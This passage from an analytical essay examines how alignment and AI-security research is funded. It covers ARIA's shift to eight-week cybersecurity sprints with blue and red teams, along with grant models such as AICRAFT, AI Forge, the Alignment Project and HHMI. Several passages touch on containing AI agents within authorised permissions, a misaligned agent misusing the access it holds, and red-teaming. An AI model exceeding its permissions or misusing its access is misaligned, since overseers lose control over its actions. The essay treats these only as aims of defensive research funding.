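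Around the same time, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as programme director. She had helped run the programme since before it began, so the handover was smooth, but the programme didn't get the fresh perspective a newcomer might have brought.

Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for the new direction. The first is the pace of AI progress, which led ARIA to move the £18 million into tooling. The second is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The second is arguably more serious, because the original programme was supposed to reduce the risk from advanced AI through such an agreement. A project could have met every technical milestone through 2027 without making the agreement any more likely.

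The tooling teams kept their contracts, funding and objectives. But the cancelled machine-learning organisation was supposed to approve their first requirements, supply some of the standards for judging their software and maintain it after 2027. ARIA had to find other ways to do all three. A funder that lets one project set the standard for another should therefore name a substitute in case it cancels the first.

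### Eight-week sprints

The applications area is now about cybersecurity. In May 2026 the agency offered £20 million for work on important software with mathematical proofs of its security. Under the terms in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), each team works in cycles of eight weeks:

- For six weeks, a "blue team" builds a piece of software and proves that it has certain security properties.
- For one week, a central red team tries to break it. The red team has been able to watch the work from the start, and reports every attack it tried.
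- In the final week, the blue team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA.

Short cycles would have made little sense before AI could write proofs. ARIA notes that verifying seL4, a small operating-system core with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, four people would verify about 160 lines in six weeks. ARIA allows each team to spend an average of up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over seven cycles, that could total £1.4 million, out of a grant of £2.5 million to £3.5 million.

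A proof checker can confirm that the blue team's software meets its specification, but not that the specification is the right one. One of ARIA's suggested targets is SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers. A blue team might prove that no malformed message can crash the server or skip the login. An attacker who had stolen an administrator's key could still log in without contradicting the proof. The red team looks for such gaps and for false assumptions about the rest of the computer. Dalrymple had criticised red-teaming as a way to show that an AI system is safe, but red-teaming is much more useful when proofs already rule out many possible attacks.

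The review at the end of a cycle is also less strict than the gate it replaced. It determines what the team will do next, but the call does not make continued funding depend on surviving the attack. ARIA judges a project's success by the strength of the proofs and the results of the attacks, and also by whether the threat is realistic, the software matters and anyone is likely to use it. Most of these criteria require judgement, although whether a proof is valid has a definite answer.

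Frequent new targets make sense because AI improves every few months. A fixed target for November 2027, when the projects are due to end, might be trivial by then. But a team that picks a harder target each time has no constant measure of progress. ARIA could provide one by testing both the team's system and the best off-the-shelf AI on the same reference problem in every cycle. In its 2025 machine-learning call, ARIA similarly asked applicants to measure themselves against a baseline.

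By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, more than it had planned for in the call. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA had expected the red team to work with three to five blue teams at once, so a single week of attacks per cycle may provide rather little testing unless ARIA has paid for more testers.

Teams that started on 1 September will have faced one round of attacks by early December. A larger review follows the third cycle, in about February 2027, so it is too early to judge the new approach by its results.

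New blue teams can still apply. The call had promised roughly monthly reviews of later applications, but ARIA now reviews them in quarterly batches and may make no awards in a given round, according to its current funding page, *Safeguarded AI*. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing gave 31 October as the autumn round's deadline and 30 November as the date for telling applicants the outcome.

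### Adaptation or retreat

One reading of this history is that the ARPA model worked well. A programme director noticed that the world had changed, a few senior people agreed within days, and ARIA moved the money to something that looked more useful. A funder that had committed £18 million for two years might have paid a team to build what AI companies were about to build anyway. ARIA also let existing projects finish, which limited the harm to researchers who had trusted it.

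There are also good reasons for the new subject. In the May call, ARIA cited an Anthropic model that had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. If AI makes attacks much easier, secure software becomes more urgent, whether or not it is easy to measure. DARPA's HACMS programme had also shown that the approach could work, when formally verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

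The less flattering reading is that ARIA moved from AI safety in general towards the part a computer can check. The original programme aimed to reduce the danger from rogue AI by changing how the world uses its most powerful systems, whereas the new one secures particular pieces of software. ARIA ended the machine-learning work and the second phase of the applications before either could show whether verified controllers would compete with ordinary AI or whether companies would adopt them, so two of the three objections Dalrymple set out to answer remain largely untested.

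The move partly resembles the drift towards easier problems that Wentworth compared to searching under a streetlight. But Dalrymple's programme was always about things that a computer could check, and it never tried to give AI systems better goals. ARIA kept the method and chose specifications that people can write with more confidence. Proving that a controller will not injure anyone requires a trustworthy model of the physical world, while proving that a program never grants access without a valid login mostly requires an accurate description of the program and the computer it runs on.

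Some of the new work also bears directly on AI risk. One target suggested in the ARIA call is a system that gives an AI agent access only to particular files and tools. The team has to prove that the agent cannot exceed its permissions even if an attacker has taken control of it. These restrictions could also limit the damage from a misaligned agent, but they would not reveal whether the agent was misaligned or stop it from misusing the permissions it had.

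The programme relies on AI agents to do much of the work, and Ammann acknowledges that their usefulness still depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are". She lists as an open question whether ARIA should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, so someone else has to fund the research that would answer it.

ARIA probably made a good decision about the £18 million, at least for the proof-finding work, and the programme now has a narrower goal that its teams are more likely to reach. The gates had little to do with either change. ARIA changed course before most of them were due, because of AI progress outside the programme and fading hopes for an international agreement. Nearly all the evidence about those reasons comes from ARIA, which naturally presents the changes as good management.

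The same reasoning could soon apply to the cybersecurity projects. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already verified widely used software at the level of machine code, which is close to what ARIA is paying its blue teams to do. If off-the-shelf AI can do the same work by the time of the February review, ARIA will again have to ask what its teams add.

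## Short trials and ungated grants for alignment research

ARIA kept its reviews and made them more frequent. Other funders of alignment research have moved the main funding decision to a different point or given researchers longer to work before it. AICRAFT, run by the technology company AE Studio with DARPA funding, tests ideas for two weeks. AI Forge, a larger American programme, funds universities for a year. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, fund projects for up to about two years. The table also includes the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American non-profit that funds biomedical scientists for longer.

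| Funder | What it pays for | When it reviews the work | Who decides | What ends the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICRAFT | Engineering work on six ideas | After two weeks | DARPA, on AE Studio's recommendation | No three-month extension |
| AI Forge | University projects | At a demonstration after 12 months | A governing council | The award runs out |
| Alignment Project, government-funded grants | Projects, usually £50,000 to £1 million | Every month | The British science department | Poor progress, or 30 working days' notice |
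| Coefficient Giving | Projects or whole organisations | No gate named in its 2025 call | Its own staff | The grant runs out |
| HHMI | A scientist, usually for five years at first | Before renewal | A panel of outside scientists | Non-renewal, then two years of phased-out funding |

### Two weeks to test an idea

AE Studio guessed that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them. It asked for 500-word proposals by late March 2026 and planned to choose six. Each researcher would receive $1,000 and a report, and would spend about two hours a week with AE Studio's engineers, who would put in at least 60 hours of work. AE Studio wanted risky ideas that might otherwise go untested, and it counted quickly proving an idea wrong as a useful result.

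Two weeks is enough to test some ideas. Engineers can train a small model on filtered data and see whether it still learns an unwanted behavior, or check whether a simple classifier can detect lies from a model's internal activity. These tests are quick because the models and most of the code already exist, and a large effect will show up in a few runs. Two weeks is too short to learn whether a training method stays safe as models grow, or to settle a hard theoretical question. ARC's researchers needed about a person-year to find out that their conjecture was false. Poor results after two weeks may also just reflect the engineers' inexperience with the problem.

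A short trial will often mislead, but it can still be worth running because it is cheap. In the earlier example, a full project cost 5 units, a sound line of research was worth 60, and one line in ten was sound. A test that passed 60 per cent of sound lines and 40 per cent of unsound ones was slightly worse than no gate when it came after a first phase costing 1 unit. The expected value was 0.92, compared with 1.0. Suppose a two-week trial is just as unreliable, but costs 0.1 units and comes before the project starts:

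0.1 × 0.6 × 60 − 0.1 − 0.42 × 5 = 1.4

The same poor test now helps, because the funder has spent almost nothing on the lines it rejects.

Six pilots are too few to show whether this works. If one idea in ten is sound, there is a 53 per cent chance that none of the six is sound. An idea that passes the trial above still has only a 14 per cent chance of being sound, so a three-month extension would probably go to an unsound idea. AE Studio also hoped the pilots would help make the case for much larger government spending on alignment, which gives it some reason to favour ideas that look good quickly. It promised each researcher a report but did not commit to publishing the results. Without a public record of the failures, other funders may repeat them, and nobody outside AE Studio can check how well a two-week result predicts a three-month one.

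### One year and a final demonstration

DARPA and the US National Science Foundation developed AI Forge with CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* page, the programme funds university research on interpretability, controlling AI systems and making them resistant to attack. DARPA first spoke of projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first round capped each project at $1.5 million, excluding computing costs.

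According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a university submits a five-page abstract on one of the published challenges. The governing council invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and chooses the winners, who get 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council. The process it describes has no gate between the award and the demonstration, although the non-profit that administers the awards could add conditions when it negotiates each contract.

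Much of the selection therefore happens before the research starts, and some happens before the council sees anything. Each university can submit only one abstract per round, so its administrators may have to choose among their researchers, and they could easily favor a well-known professor over someone with an unusual idea.

A single demonstration at the end should distort the work less than the series DARPA required for its autonomous land vehicle. However, new calls are due about every six months. A team that wanted a second year without a gap in funding would probably have to bid halfway through its first project, if the rules let it bid at all. The bid would then act as an unofficial gate at six months, with the team judged on its proposal rather than on a milestone.

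A demonstration also suits some challenges better than others. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists keeping AI agents within authorised limits among the second round's challenges, and a red team can test that in front of the council. Another challenge is verifying scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise. The council may be unable to tell whether a demonstration of that succeeded.

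In August 2026 AI Forge's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, so the programme cannot yet show whether a year without a gate produces better research.

### The Alignment Project's monthly reviews

The Alignment Project may be the most open of these funds. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first awards went to projects in fields as varied as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that nobody knows which methods will last as AI improves, so the field needs exploratory and conceptual work that is "uncorrelated" with what the large laboratories do. This is a good reason not to give every project the same milestone.

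The contract is much stricter than this suggests, at least for grants funded by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Under its standard agreement, DSIT pays monthly in arrears and reviews each grant monthly against agreed performance measures. After a review it can continue the grant, change its size, redefine the measures, require an improvement plan or end the funding. If it considers progress unsatisfactory, it can also demand repayment of money already spent, though it must first give researchers a reasonable chance to fix any problem it thinks they can fix. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. The fund's other backers may use different terms.

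ARIA (2024), whose programmes rely much more openly on active management, provides for quarterly reviews in its own template.

In practice, the monthly review may be fairly relaxed. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) promises monitoring in proportion to a project's length and value, typically through a monthly call with a "research sponsor" at the institute. If a team cannot finish, a formal review may lead to termination or a partial refund, unless the team has valid reasons. ARPA-E's managers likewise ended few projects despite strict milestones. But researchers read the contract before they know how leniently the funder will apply it, and the lemonade-stand experiment suggests that the threat of termination can discourage exploration even when funders rarely carry it out.

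Monthly measures would suit some of the first 60 projects better than others. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a way of training AI whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, so they could report each month how closely their results match it. Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their colleagues are using economic theory to design rules and incentives around AI systems. They could report how many models they had analysed, but that count would be little evidence of whether the theory was any good.

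The fund screened out projects mainly at the application stage, when it chose 60 from more than 800 applications. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. The staff who helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals did not sit on the final panel, which reduced the risk of favouring projects they had helped to write. The fund also required clear, tangible outputs, which probably made it harder for researchers to apply if they could not predict what form an answer to their question would take.

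A successful project has no guaranteed next phase. UK AISI had planned to open another round in summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* page later described a similar programme that year as unlikely. The institute recommended only four to six months for projects it funded directly. Research that needs three years could therefore lose its funding because the programme ended, however good its results were.

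### Choosing carefully and then leaving people alone

Coefficient Giving comes closer to funding without gates. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025), issued under its former name, Open Philanthropy, offered roughly $40 million in grants, typically between $50,000 and $5 million each. Applicants first submitted 300 words, and the funder aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. It would fund projects lasting six months to two years. It would also pay an existing research organisation's general costs, which lets the organisation drop a failing project without asking permission. The call explains how staff choose grants but sets no milestones for the funded work.

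Even so, the funder had firm preferences among the 21 research areas it listed, starring eight favourites and setting a higher bar for three others. Most of the favourites involve experiments on existing models, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave. Two of the three disfavoured areas were conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Milestones for these two areas would be among the hardest for a manager to write, so dropping the gates does not by itself send money to unmeasurable work.

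The funder may have had good reasons for the higher bar. Reviewers find it harder to tell a good conceptual proposal from a bad one, and a bad one can use up money for years. The funder also admitted that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew well, so a researcher from an unfamiliar school of thought might do better under a milestone that anyone could check.

### Evidence from biomedical scientists

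*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similar scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The usual NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure. HHMI chose "people, not projects" and typically renewed their appointments at least once. For a renewal, scientists submitted only their five best papers and a short plan, then defended their work before a panel. The first review was fairly lenient and the second more demanding, so HHMI had gates, but they came late.

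Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists appointed by HHMI between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young biologists. They estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from characteristics such as career age, NIH funding and earlier high-impact papers, then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI's choices. In one version, a prize winner with a 50 per cent chance of appointment counted fully, and one with a 10 per cent chance counted a ninth as much. As a second check, they compared how each scientist's work changed after the date of appointment.

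In their preferred estimates, HHMI funding increased the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. HHMI scientists were also more likely to change topics, and their papers used newer keywords.

The scientists also published 35 per cent more flops, papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of greater risk-taking. But the scientists published 39 per cent more papers in total, so the share of flops may hardly have changed. Their change of topics is better evidence of exploration.

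The main weakness is that HHMI picked people it expected to do unusually well. The weighting can adjust for past papers and funding, but not for promise the jury saw that isn't in the data. Azoulay and colleagues had no information on the runners-up, who would have made a better comparison. HHMI scientists also received generous budgets, expert feedback and prestige, which could itself attract citations. The study is reasonable evidence that the whole package helped, but it cannot separate the effect of a late gate from the effects of money and talent.

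The paper also describes how Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects in 1980. Reviewers disliked the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, and advised Capecchi to drop it. Capecchi put almost all the effort into it anyway and had strong results within four years. At the renewal, NIH's reviewers wrote that they were glad Capecchi had ignored them. Capecchi later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Under DSIT's terms, a researcher who dropped the agreed work for a different idea could be in breach of contract, because only DSIT may change the funded activities. Capecchi's case is well known because the gamble succeeded, so it cannot show how often such gambles do.

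An alignment funder would find it harder to copy HHMI's way of choosing people. Its jury looked for scientists who had already made an important independent discovery, and it treated NIH grants as evidence that they could run a laboratory. HHMI, the more forgiving funder, was relying partly on the judgements of the stricter NIH. Alignment is a younger field, and its schools may disagree about which discoveries are important. Five years is also a long time in AI, though a scientist who is free to change topics can respond to new models more easily than one tied to a project.

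### What it costs to do without gates

Without a gate, a failing line of research can keep its funding until the grant ends. In the running example, 100 units spent on ungated projects have a total expected value of 20, compared with 78 under the 70/30 gate, so a funder needs a good reason to go without the gate.

One possible reason is that researchers know more than their managers. Suppose a team can tell after phase one whether its line is sound, with 80 per cent accuracy. If it stops when the signs are bad and uses the remaining money for something else worth its cost, the expected value per project is:

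0.1 × 0.8 × 60 − 1 − 0.26 × 4 = 2.76

This is better than the 1.84 from the manager's gate. But if the team is too attached to the idea to stop, the value is only 1.0. An ungated grant therefore does as well as the gate if about 48 per cent of teams would stop on their own. Researchers are more likely to stop if they can keep the money, which favours funding people or organisations over projects.

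The other drawback appears at renewal, when a funder with no measure of results will probably rely on the applicant's reputation. Well-known researchers may deserve their reputations, but they tend to belong to established schools of thought, and their colleagues often write their references. If each generation of grant-holders helps choose the next, a school can keep its funding long after its ideas have stopped working.

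HHMI's rule that its own scientists could not serve on renewal panels would help with this. An alignment funder could also add at least one reviewer from a rival school of thought, and ask applicants for their most informative failure as well as their best papers. It could reserve some grants for people whom none of the reviewers know. These grants would be riskier, so they could start with a trial like AICRAFT's.

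### Open grants first, gates later

A funder could combine these methods by starting with cheap trials, then funding the better ideas for two or three years without a gate. During those years, an examiner would run a proposed test on every project, but the scores would not affect anyone's funding. The contract should say so clearly. As Azoulay told MIT News, "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

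At the end, the funder could compare the scores with what the projects achieved, which ARPA-E cannot do for the projects it stopped. The funder would turn the test into a gate only if high scores had predicted something it cared about, such as whether rival groups could reproduce the results or whether a method still worked on the next generation of models.

This would teach the funder more about bad projects than about good ones. If one in ten projects were sound, a programme of 60 would contain 54 unsound projects and only 6 sound ones. The funder could estimate fairly well how often the test passes unsound projects, but not how often it passes sound ones. A test that passed projects at random half the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least four of the six sound ones. Several funders would need to use the same test and share their results before anyone could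 be confident about it.

Waiting also has a drawback. Suppose a funder has two rounds of 100 units each and a test that is equally likely to be the 70/30 or the 55/45 kind. The funder could use the test in both rounds, or leave the first round ungated, find out which kind of test it is, and use it in the second round only if it is the better kind. The table gives the total expected value of each plan.

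| | Gate from the start | Open first, then a gate if the test is good |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers propose the same projects either way | 94 | 69 |
| A gate cuts the share of sound lines from 10% to 7% | 9 | 44 |

If gates do not change what researchers propose, the funder should start with gates, even though the test may be poor. If gates drive away sound but risky ideas, open grants are much better. The two plans do equally well when a gate lowers the share of sound research lines to about 8.7 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours open grants, because it assumes that one round is enough to find out how good the test is.

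A test that predicted well when funding didn't depend on it may stop predicting well once teams have a reason to game it. To check for this, the funder could keep some teams on ungated grants permanently and give them the same test. If the gated teams' scores rose faster but their methods worked no better on new models, the funder should stop using the test as a gate.
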